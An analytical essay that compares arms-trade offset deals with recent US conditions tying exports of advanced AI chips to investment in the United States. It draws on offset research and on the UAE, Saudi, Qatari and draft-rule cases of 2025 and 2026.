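# What arms-trade offset deals predict about investment-for-compute bargains

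## Arms offsets, AI chips and export licences

An offset is a condition of a foreign arms sale that requires the seller to invest, buy or share technology in the buying country. Governments have demanded offsets for decades, and most customers of American arms firms do so today. Since 2025 the United States has reversed the direction of the obligation for some exports of advanced AI chips, tying them to investment by the buyer in the United States. This condition is called investment matching below. An offset returns part of the purchase price to the buying country, whereas investment matching requires the buyer to send money to the seller's country on top of the price of the chips. Chip bargains of this kind are too new to have much of a record, but offsets have a long one that economists, auditors and anti-corruption researchers have studied.

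### How an offset works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects data on offsets. Its *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026) gives the current official American definition, "compensation practices required as a condition of purchase" of defence goods or services. Goodman (2024), in *Blissfully Blind*, a study of corruption risks for the campaign group Transparency International, calls them side deals that would not exist without the arms sale. Some governments dislike the word "offset" and prefer "industrial collaboration" or "industrial participation".

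In a hypothetical sale, a government orders a fleet of aircraft from a foreign manufacturer for $1 billion and sets the offset obligation at 100% of the contract, to be met over ten years. The manufacturer now owes the country $1 billion of activity that the country's offset authority will accept. It hires a local engineering firm to make tail sections for the aircraft, at $40 million a year. Over the first five years, it also invests $600 million in a factory for pharmaceutical packaging. Each year the manufacturer files a claim, and the authority checks it and subtracts the approved amount from the obligation. After five years the approved total is $800 million, which covers the whole factory and half of the tail sections. If the parts orders run for the full ten years, the manufacturer meets its obligation. If it drops the local firm after year seven, the total stops at $880 million, and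 any penalty in the agreement applies to the missing $120 million.

The tail sections are a direct offset, since they concern the weapon sold. The packaging factory is an indirect offset, a term that covers any other business. *Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs, 2025) gives examples of both. A tank maker provides a direct offset when it builds a plant where the buyer can assemble its own tanks. Indirect offsets include training the buyer's astronauts as part of a fighter deal and building a shrimp farm to go with a ground radar.

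The FAQ in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* sorts offset transactions into nine categories. Co-production, in which two governments agree that the buyer's industry will build all or part of the weapon, is always direct, and so is subcontracting of parts. Purchases of ready-made goods from local firms are always indirect. Investment, technology transfer, training, credit assistance and licensed production can be either, and the ninth category is "other". The FAQ also distinguishes a transaction's actual value, the dollar value of the goods and services, from its credit value, the amount the foreign authority takes off the obligation. The two were equal in the invented sale, but in practice they often differ because many authorities apply a multiplier, a factor that raises or lowers the credit to favour the activities they want.

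Most exporters would rather do without offsets, as Hobbs notes, but they accept them because competition lets buyers judge the whole package and not just the weapon. Even when American firms held more than 45% of the world arms market, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade 1996* (1996) described them as "highly vulnerable to offset demands". Buyers' demands depended on their wealth and existing industry. Rich countries with an arms industry steered work and technology to their own defence and aerospace firms, newly industrialised countries wanted know-how, and poorer ones generally sought indirect offsets that would start profitable civilian businesses or build infrastructure.

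### How large the offset trade is

Almost every country that buys American weapons imposes some kind of offset on large purchases, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Military Exports*. Goodman writes that most importing governments set the obligation between 30% and 100% of the contract.

US offset figures come from the firms that sell the arms, which must report each offset agreement worth more than $5 million and each transaction for which they claim a credit of $250,000 or more. About thirty firms file, and the Bureau of Industry and Security totals their figures in an annual report to Congress. The latest report listed in the bureau's *Offsets in Defense Trade* is the twenty-eighth, dated May 2024.

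In the first report in the series, from 1996, the Bureau of Industry and Security calculated that offset obligations averaged 54.8% of the contract value in 1993 and 1994, excluding two unusually large sales. The average in government data for 1980 to 1987 was about 57.2%. Between the two periods, indirect offsets grew from about 53% of the total to about 67%, though the earlier figure covers new agreements and the later one covers transactions. The bureau also noticed that countries tend to ask for more as they gain experience. These average obligations are three decades old, but they fall within the range Goodman gives for recent years. About half the contract price is a fair rule of thumb for the obligation, but it shouldn't be relied on for a particular sale.

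Global dollar estimates are rough. The consulting firm Avascent, whose projection Goodman cites, expected arms companies to take on $371 billion of offsets between 2021 and 2025, including $172 billion in Europe. Hobbs reports estimates that offsets equal 30% to 40% of the value of the world arms trade. Goodman estimates obligations of between $36.5 billion and $52.4 billion for a single US arms-sales programme over fiscal years 2021 and 2022, or at least about $18 billion a year. Goodman also argues that the Commerce Department is not collecting all of firms' offset agreements. One gap is deliberate, since the reporting rules exclude any agreement that an American firm's foreign subsidiary signs and fulfils by itself, so the official numbers are probably best treated as a minimum.

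### The verdict of the research

In the best-known assessment of offsets' effects on buying countries, *Arms Trade Offsets and Development*, Brauer and Dunne (2005) reviewed the empirical studies and found "virtually no case" in which offsets had brought unambiguous net benefits to a country's economic development. Offset deals generally cost more than buying the same weapons off the shelf, created little new or lasting employment, and, with very few exceptions, led to no significant technology transfer, even within the military sector. Brauer and Dunne (2009) reviewed the evidence again in *Arms Trade Offsets* and reached the same conclusions. They added that the United States and the European Union had both taken official positions against offsets, but that the practice was still flourishing.

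Brauer and Dunne know the cases well, having edited a book that contains more than a dozen from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. But nobody can observe the same country making the same purchase without the offset, which limits what case studies can show. "Unambiguous" is also a demanding standard, and a deal with mixed results would fail it. The finding on price is harder to dismiss, since it contradicts the usual political argument for offsets, that they make an expensive import pay for itself.

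The verdict is about economic development, but governments also want other things. Goodman lists access to military technology and closer political and military ties with the exporting country among the benefits that supporters claim. A government that bought a fighter fleet partly to strengthen its ties with Washington might accept a poor return on a packaging factory. That would partly explain why offsets persist despite their poor reputation among economists.

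The US government's official position, as stated by the Bureau of Industry and Security, is that offsets are "economically inefficient and market distorting". A 1992 law forbids federal agencies to encourage them or commit American firms to them, unless the president approves an exception. Hobbs examined arms deals with the United Arab Emirates, Poland and India and found evidence, stronger in some cases than in others, that the government occasionally helps with offsets. The bureau, which compiles the yearly reports on offsets, also decides who may buy advanced American AI chips.

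### AI chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic. The model starts as billions of numbers, called weights, with no useful pattern. A training program feeds it text or other data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats the cycle a huge number of times. Training the most capable models, called frontier models, takes tens of thousands of chips or more, connected to work as a single machine, in data centres that can draw as much power as a city. Running a finished model for its users also takes chips. This processing power is called compute, and a country or company without it cannot train a frontier model or serve one to many people.

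A few American firms design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia is by far the largest seller; AMD is its main American rival, and Google and Amazon design chips of their own. Nvidia's lead comes from its software tools and networking equipment as well as its processors. Programmers have been writing AI software around those tools for well over a decade, so a customer who switches has to rework code that already runs. The networking equipment joins thousands of chips together. A newcomer would need manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading designs, and a supply of specialised memory that only a few firms can produce. Chinese companies, above all Huawei, do make AI chips, but export controls on manufacturing equipment have limited the quality and number of those chips.

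The chips are American designs made largely in Asia. The US government can still control their export because US rules also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

### What an export licence does

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item abroad. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, naming the item, its recipient and its intended use. The bureau consults other departments, then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the bureau handled about 30,500 applications in the calendar year and took an average of 62 days on each.

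The government can also change which products and customers face the requirement, sometimes with large effects. In 2025 the bureau restricted the Nvidia H20, a chip that firms had previously exported without a licence. It issued only 16 new licences in the last three quarters of that year for companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that it regards as a security concern.

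Some exports evade controls on this scale. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of them after the goods had shipped. Smugglers may get servers across a border, but a government that wants to build a very large data centre openly, with the manufacturer's support, has no practical way to avoid the licence. Because it needs US approval, US officials can ask for something in return.

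### The AI diffusion rule

For a few months in 2025, a formula seemed likely to settle most of these decisions. In January the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule put countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. Most countries were in the middle tier, which capped the number of chips they could buy. The caps could rise if data-centre operators met strict security and reporting standards or if a government reached an understanding with Washington.

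The rule also governed where companies could locate compute. A company from one of the favoured countries could get permission to build beyond the caps in the middle tier if it kept 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. Nobody could export them to the embargoed countries, and elsewhere only companies headquartered in the top tier could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. Models whose weights anyone could already download were exempt.

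In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary to withdraw the rule, arguing that countries subject to its caps would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something simpler.

The announcement was a press release, so calling it a repeal of the diffusion rule, as people commonly do, overstates what happened. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, of the kind that an agency must submit to both houses of Congress before it can take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still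 legally in force at that point, though no one was applying it.

By then, the Commerce Department had drafted and withdrawn the promised replacement, a rule on global access to AI chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, reported that the department sent the draft to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. The draft would have required American approval for exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026); an official called it preliminary.

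The administration has not enforced the caps or replaced them with a general rule, and has instead dealt with some of the largest buyers one at a time. Jenner & Block had named direct negotiation between governments as one possible successor to the rule, and suggested that new chip restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade talks. By the end of 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed technology partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among its achievements for the year. The diffusion rule would have placed both countries in its capped middle tier.

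## The deals that trade investment for AI chips

Since May 2025, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have promised large investments in the United States and won American approval to import advanced AI chips. Only the UAE has clearly accepted a condition that ties the two together, so that more chips mean more investment. That condition resembles an arms offset, in which the obligation also depends on the size of the sale.

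### What counts as investment matching

Investment matching requires the buyer of AI chips to invest a set amount in the seller's country for each dollar of chips or data centre it gets. The match ratio is the required investment per dollar of chips. At a ratio of 1, a buyer that imports $3 billion of chips owes $3 billion of investment. "Buyer" here loosely means the country that hosts the data centre, even if foreign companies own the chips. In the UAE, for example, American cloud companies are supposed to own most of the chips, while Emirati investors supply the matching money.

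Three other terms appear in the same negotiations. A general investment pledge is a promise to invest a total sum that doesn't depend on chip imports. A security condition covers how the recipient guards and uses the chips, including who may enter the building, who may rent the computing power remotely and what the operator must report. A fee on sales gives the seller's government a share of the revenue. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the sales.

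These arrangements differ in what happens if the buyer doubles its order. The required investment doubles under matching, while a general pledge stays the same. A security condition may get stricter but still sends no money to the seller's country. A fee also doubles, but whoever pays it gets nothing back, whereas an investor owns an asset that may earn a return.

| Bargain | Investment matching | General pledge | Security conditions | Fee on sales |
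|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2025–26 | Yes, reportedly dollar for dollar | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Yes | None announced |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | None published; one second-hand report of a match | $600 billion, later nearly $1 trillion | Yes | None announced |
| Qatar, 2026 | None stated | Part of a $1.2 trillion partnership | Yes | None announced |
| Draft US rule, March 2026 (withdrawn) | Investment considered for the largest orders, no ratio reported | None reported | Yes | None reported |
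| H200 sales to China | None announced | None announced | Yes | 25% |

### The UAE deal

In March 2025, two months before its chip agreement with the United States, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years. By October it had still not broken that sum down into specific projects. The two governments announced the chip agreement, a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, on 15 May during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the framework's main project, a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt in the first phase. The Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would have access to its computing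 power.

The investment condition appeared in a White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit. The UAE had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as" its own. The sum needed to match capacity in this way can differ a good deal from a dollar-for-dollar match. If a data centre in Abu Dhabi cost $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips, a dollar-for-dollar match on the chips would require $6 billion of investment in the United States. An equally powerful American data centre would cost about $10 billion if prices were similar in the two countries. But the word "finance" loosens the condition, since a loan to an American developer might satisfy it. The White House also described the AI agreement as supporting the $1.4 trillion pledge, so the same dollar could perhaps count towards both.

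The two governments have not published the agreement. The official summary, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, mentions an Emirati investment programme in American digital infrastructure and a working group to monitor progress, but gives no match ratio or number of chips. The number usually cited comes from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year (*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*).

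In October 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first licences under the deal. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report, is the main source for their terms. The licences covered Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle. They followed what a US official called concrete Emirati plans to invest a reciprocal amount. Under the accord, the UAE would match chip shipments with investment "on a dollar-for-dollar basis". Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, but G42 received none in the first batch.

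The official declined to give the value of either the chips or the investment, so outsiders cannot check whether the two were equal. The licences followed plans to invest, a weaker requirement than completed investment. Bloomberg's sources expected the timing of later permits to depend partly on how those plans developed. A match ratio of 1 is the best description available, but it comes from press reports, not a published text of the deal.

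On 19 November 2025 the US government authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The limit was on total computing power, so the companies could order a different number of other models. For G42 this was about a third of the yearly amount that Washington had reportedly planned. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and contained nothing about investment. The investment match may still have applied to G42 through the May framework. On the same day the UAE's ambassador to Washington welcomed the decision in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) and pointed to Emirati investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories.

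In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences to send advanced chips to the most important recipients in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempts Emirati government agencies, G42, the related company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. The bureau also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company whose dealings with a Trump family cryptocurrency business have drawn criticism.

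The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or obtain a new authorisation by then. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define what becoming an American company would involve. Recipients in the UAE that are not on the list still need licences. For the most advanced chips, the bureau is relying on a worldwide requirement from the AI diffusion rule that it has declined to enforce in most other countries, according to the law firm Covington in *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

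The July rule contains no match ratio. The accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), reported only that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its investment commitments, including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The commitment therefore outlasted the licences, but officials can no longer delay a listed company's licence when the investment is late. The bureau presented the new status mainly as recognition of military cooperation, including Emirati support for the American campaign against Iran, so it is hard to tell how much of its access the UAE obtained through investment.

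### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

In May 2025 Saudi Arabia made commitments worth $600 billion, according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington that November. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership* reports that the kingdom raised the figure during the visit to nearly $1 trillion, for infrastructure, technology and industry in general. The two governments also signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which aims to use Saudi land, energy and geography to build clusters of AI infrastructure, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025).

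The evidence for a Saudi match ratio is thin. An article on the technology site 3DTested, *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*, says the Saudi and Emirati licences reportedly require a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. It gives no source for the Saudi half of the claim, and the Bloomberg report described the dollar-for-dollar term only for the UAE. On the day of its chip approval, Humain announced plans to expand into American data centres and to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years (HUMAIN, 2025). The American data centres could be matched investment or ordinary business expansion. Without a published term, it seems safer to class the Saudi deal as a general pledge with security conditions.

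Qatar's deal is the newest and has the most chips approved for a named national company. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it would authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. QAI's share is a third, compared with the fifth reportedly planned for G42. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

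Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), a Dow Jones report, says the Qatari order is larger than the 35,000 chips approved for each of the UAE and Saudi Arabia a year earlier. That comparison leaves out the October 2025 licences for American companies in the UAE. If its chips arrive at an even pace, Qatar would receive roughly 140,000 a year, well below the 500,000 a year reportedly planned for the UAE.

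In its announcement, the Commerce Department cited a May 2025 agreement on an economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion, which includes direct investment by Qatar in American projects. The department did not say how much of that total was investment or tie the investment to the number of chips. Qatar may have a private match ratio, since the full text of its deal is not public and the UAE's ratio never appeared in an official announcement either. But the administration publicized the UAE's matching commitment in both May 2025 and July 2026, and it would have had good reason to do the same for Qatar. The omission suggests, but does not prove, that Qatar has no such obligation.

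### The draft rule of March 2026

In the draft rule that it withdrew in March 2026, the Commerce Department considered asking large buyers worldwide for investment. The draft was never published and is known only from press reports. Alper and Nellis, who reported on it for Reuters on 5 March, had seen a document that set requirements by order size.

Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. It could be exempt only if the seller monitored the chips and the recipient ran software that stopped anyone from linking them to others in a larger cluster. Capacity's *Washington* (2026), a data-centre trade article, describes a fairly simple review for purchases of up to 1,000 GB300s. Larger buyers would need clearance before applying for a licence, and might have to disclose their business models. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to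 give assurances to the American government, which the administration had already required of Saudi Arabia. American export control officials might also visit the site for installations of up to 200,000 chips.

Reuters reported that, for 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering requiring foreign nations to either invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. In 3DTested's version, the largest buyers would need to do both. The Reuters wording deserves more weight because its reporters, Alper and Nellis, saw the document, but they also stressed that the rules could change. No report gives a match ratio, so the rule might have led to true matching or just to a sum that each country negotiated with Washington.

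The two accounts also differ on whose chips would count towards the threshold. Reuters referred to exports to foreign nations, whereas 3DTested referred to 200,000 chips held by a single organisation in one country. Under 3DTested's version, QAI's later allocation of 100,000 chips would have been half the threshold.

The department acknowledged in March that it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Middle East agreements, and promised not to return to the diffusion rule. Unlike that rule, its draft covered close allies and left out model weights. A former official told Freifeld that the draft's withdrawal after about two weeks of formal review probably reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to pursue AI supremacy and protect national security.

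No general investment rule has replaced it. On 16 March, three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department invited American industry groups to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Morgan Lewis reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the diffusion rule and would work on other rules instead.

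Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a November interim rule aimed at Chinese companies that use foreign data centres to get around the chip controls. The rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a high risk of diversion. Johnson reports no investment condition, but the rule gives Washington an opening to ask for one, because it can bargain over the licences these countries need. Before November, the controls applied to roughly 40 countries, by Capacity's count.

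### The case for matching

American officials have given separate reasons for selling chips to the Gulf and for demanding investment in return. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in October 2025 that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", while Biden's had pushed countries there "into China's arms". This argument supports exporting chips whether or not buyers have to invest in return. An expensive investment requirement could even weaken it by making Chinese chips more attractive.

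The simplest reason for the match itself is money for American industry. The White House said the Emirati commitments would contribute to an American boom in AI infrastructure, semiconductors and energy, and lead to well-paid jobs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the May 2025 agreement for promoting "major investment in advanced semiconductors and data centers" in both countries. On this view, access to the chips is worth more than Nvidia's price for them, and the United States should collect some of the difference. The draft rule would have extended this idea, and Alper and Nellis observed that it would give the administration ample leverage to negotiate investments, one of Trump's priorities.

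A capacity match is also meant to keep exports from moving AI infrastructure out of the United States. The July 2026 rule describes Emirati access to chips as coming "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". If the UAE must pay for an equally powerful data centre in America each time it builds one at home, its own expansion adds to American capacity. That argument depends on nobody building the American data centre otherwise.

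Emirati representatives describe the bargain as a partnership rather than a payment for chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls it a "Gold Standard" for cooperation and refers to hundreds of billions of dollars of Emirati investment in both countries. Al Otaiba describes the American projects as part of a long-term strategy. This may be diplomatic politeness, but a country with a large sovereign wealth fund might well want to own American data centres even if it got no chips in return. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the November 2025 approvals as part of a wider American policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for later deals.

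### The objections

Saif Khan, a former national security official under Biden who now works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the March draft could help stop the diversion of chips to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" and worried that the administration meant to use them as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". If an ally suspects that a security check is really a request for money, it has less reason to cooperate with later checks.

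Capacity defends the buyers on grounds of digital sovereignty. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to national AI programmes, several of them designed to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Under the draft, they would have needed Washington's approval before they could build. Matching would add to this grievance, since a government would have to invest in American data centres to have its own. The Emirati officials in the Bloomberg report had the more practical complaint that the approvals were too slow.

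Chip companies have mostly objected to delay and complexity. They argued that the diffusion rule would make it hard for American companies to sell abroad. Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* (2026) predicted that they would welcome a new system that approved applications quickly, and oppose one that restricted exports or led to major refusals. Neither Nvidia nor AMD commented on the draft at the time. Matched investment doesn't take revenue from chip companies directly, and they might gain from it because the American data centres would need chips too. Their risk is that customers buy less. 3DTested argues that matching would effectively double the cost for foreign operators. That treats the matched investment as lost money, but even a sound investment ties up capital that a smaller company may not have.

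The sharpest criticism of the UAE deal came from security officials inside the Trump administration, who did not think investment made up for weak security terms. According to the Bloomberg report, Washington had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, and later raised this to as many as 500,000. Some officials felt that the United States had not got enough in return for the increase, especially on China, and that the May accord's security conditions were not detailed enough. Others in the administration and in Congress doubted that such a large site should be built abroad at all, in a country with close business ties to Beijing.

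Sacks answered that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. Lutnick had told lawmakers in 2025 that allies could buy chips if an approved American operator ran the data centre and the cloud service. This reassurance has been somewhat less convincing since July 2026, when the Emirati government and G42 gained the right to import chips without licences.

The two camps also disagreed about how much bargaining power the United States had. In the summer of 2025 the Chinese company Huawei was offering potential Emirati customers a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, along with remote access to better systems in China. Sacks and others saw the offer as serious competition and wanted to move faster. Some of their colleagues inferred from the offer's small size that Huawei could not supply much more. If they were right, the UAE had no good alternative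 to American chips, and Washington could have insisted on stricter security conditions as well as the investment.

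## How far the comparison with arms offsets holds

Most research on arms offsets has found them disappointing. Anyone who expects the same of investment matching is arguing by analogy, roughly as follows:

1. Offsets and investment matching both tie the sale of a strategic product to a separate investment.
2. Governments negotiate both with each other, partly in secret.
3. Officials judge both by their headline sums.
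4. Offsets have a record of high costs, inflated credits, investment that would have happened anyway, little technology transfer, and corruption.
5. Investment matching should therefore have the same failings.

### Testing the premises

The UAE deal ties a sale to an investment, though it involves more parties than an offset usually does. In an arms sale, one firm sells the weapon and owes the investment, so it can weigh its profit against the cost of the obligation. In the UAE deal, American cloud companies and Emirati investors split those roles. The investment is also more closely related to the product sold than a packaging factory is to a fighter jet. An American data centre needs AI chips, probably Nvidia's, so the matching investment can bring the seller more business. For Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the published terms don't make the investment depend on the number of chips, so the comparison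 with offsets is much looser.

An offset on an American weapon is normally an agreement between a foreign government and a private firm, because American policy, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *1990 Presidential Policy on Offsets*, leaves both the decision and the negotiation to "the companies involved". A firm that fails to deliver may owe a penalty. In an investment-for-compute bargain, if a government falls behind on its matching investment, Washington has to weigh its response against everything else it wants from that government, which in the UAE's case includes help against Iran.

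Both kinds of deal involve secrecy. Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, requires regulations that keep the offset information firms report confidential unless the firm agrees to release it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes totals, and it collected firms' figures for 2025 as usual. Kanniainen and Lehtonen's *Offset Contracts as an Insurance Device in Building the National Security* (2017) uses the bureau's reports to compare $171 billion of American arms contracts with offset clauses, signed between 1993 and 2014, with $71 billion of offset transactions in the same years. No such comparison is possible for the UAE deal because neither of the equivalent figures is public.

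Officials in both trades like to cite headline sums, which can be hard to interpret. When the United States eased its export controls on the UAE in July 2026, the official notice valued the UAE's direct investment in America at over $1 trillion (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE had made its ten-year pledge only sixteen months earlier, so the figure probably includes promises or other holdings as well as completed direct investment.

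Even if these similarities were exact, they would not establish the conclusion, because similar arrangements can fail for different reasons. Each failing of offsets has its own cause, and some of those causes disappear when the obligation falls on the buyer instead of the seller. For example, offsets make weapons more expensive because the seller adds the cost of its obligation to the price, but under investment matching the seller has no such cost to pass on.

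### The reversed obligation

| | Arms offset | Investment matching |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the obligation | The buyer's government | The seller's government |
| Who owes the investment | The firm that sells the weapon | Investors from the buyer's country |
| Where the investment goes | The buyer's country | The seller's country |
| Source of bargaining power | Competition between sellers | The need for an export licence and the lack of good substitutes |

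Suppose a country buys a $1 billion radar system with a 100% offset. It pays the seller $1 billion, and the seller owes it $1 billion of approved activity. If the same country buys $1 billion of AI chips at a match ratio of 1, it pays for the chips and invests another $1 billion in the United States. It owns the asset it invested in, but the jobs, construction contracts and tax revenue go to the United States.

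Which way the investment flows depends on which side has alternatives. *A Strategy for Firms Facing Offset Obligations* (Taylor, 2002) describes an offset that the American company AT&T offered Saudi Arabia in 1991 as part of its bid to sell the kingdom a communications network. AT&T agreed to transfer related technology to Saudi firms and set up a joint venture in the country. Because AT&T was bidding for the contract, the Saudi government could ask for more than a network. In 2025 Saudi Arabia wanted American AI chips, which had few good substitutes and needed the US government's permission, and this time the kingdom promised to invest in the United States.

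The reversal also means that the party making the demand no longer pays for it directly. A government that asks for a large offset can expect to pay more for its weapons, which gives it some reason to ask for less. If Washington sets a high match ratio and drives customers away, Nvidia loses the sales. Washington's reasons to hold back are mainly political, such as complaints from chip companies or the fear that customers will turn to Huawei.

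For the American economy, matching looks better than an offset. An offset moves abroad some of the work that an export creates. Using data for 1993 to 2000, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that arms exports with offsets supported about 41,700 work-years annually in the United States, while the subcontracting and purchases that firms made as offsets displaced about 9,700. The exports still produced a net gain, but offsets displaced almost a quarter of the work that the exports supported. Matching has no equivalent loss and brings in foreign money on top of the export revenue, though how much that money adds depends on whether it would have come anyway.

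### Why governments demand offsets

Many governments insist on offsets, which is odd if offsets usually cost buyers more than they return. Economists and other writers on the arms trade have suggested several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same sale.

Political cover is the least flattering reason for offsets. An expensive foreign weapon is easier to defend if the government can point to local factories and jobs. Army Technology, a trade publication, notes that offsets can deflect criticism of the choice of a foreign supplier. It cites South Africa's R29.9 billion arms programme of 1999, whose offset strategy was meant to "get the arms and keep the money at home". Voters also see only one contract price, so they cannot tell how much of it pays for the offset. In Norway, according to research that Kanniainen and Lehtonen cite, the defence authorities forbade bidders to state the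 cost of the offset in their tenders.

Gulf monarchies have less need to justify these deals to voters, and investment matching would be a poor way to do so, since the new factories and data centres are in the United States. The matching is more useful politically to the American government, because promises of domestic data centres make the controversial exports to the Gulf easier to defend, though they did not satisfy some of the administration's own security officials.

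A second explanation is that offsets let buyers take a share of the seller's profit. The makers of advanced weapons have few competitors and can charge well above their costs, while a government placing a multibillion-dollar order has bargaining power too. In *Monopoly, tying, and reciprocity*, Marin (1991) gave this explanation for countertrade, a contract that ties an export to an import and closely resembles an indirect offset. Marin argued that poorer and formerly planned economies used countertrade to extract some of Western firms' monopoly profit and subsidise their own exports with it. Taylor points out that a competitive market has no such profit to extract, and an offset there would only add costs.

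Taylor also explains why sellers don't refuse to offer offsets. In an illustrative game, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, competes with the European consortium that makes the Eurofighter. If both offer small offset packages, Lockheed earns $10 billion and the consortium $7 billion. If both offer large packages, they earn $8 billion and $5 billion. But each firm earns more with a large package whatever its rival does. If the consortium offers a small package, for example, Lockheed earns $12 billion with a large one instead of $10 billion with a small one. Both firms therefore choose large packages and together earn $4 billion less than if both had chosen small ones. Taylor concluded that American efforts to get the major exporting countries to limit offsets jointly would fail.

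American contractors have also competed against one another. Flamm (1999), in *The Policy Context for Military Aerospace Offsets*, observed that foreign governments could use this competition to get American technology on good terms, while US policy, which must not favour one contractor over another, did nothing to strengthen the firms' position. Export licensing for AI chips gives Washington the coordination that arms sellers lack, because a buyer can compare Nvidia with AMD but both companies need a licence from the same office.

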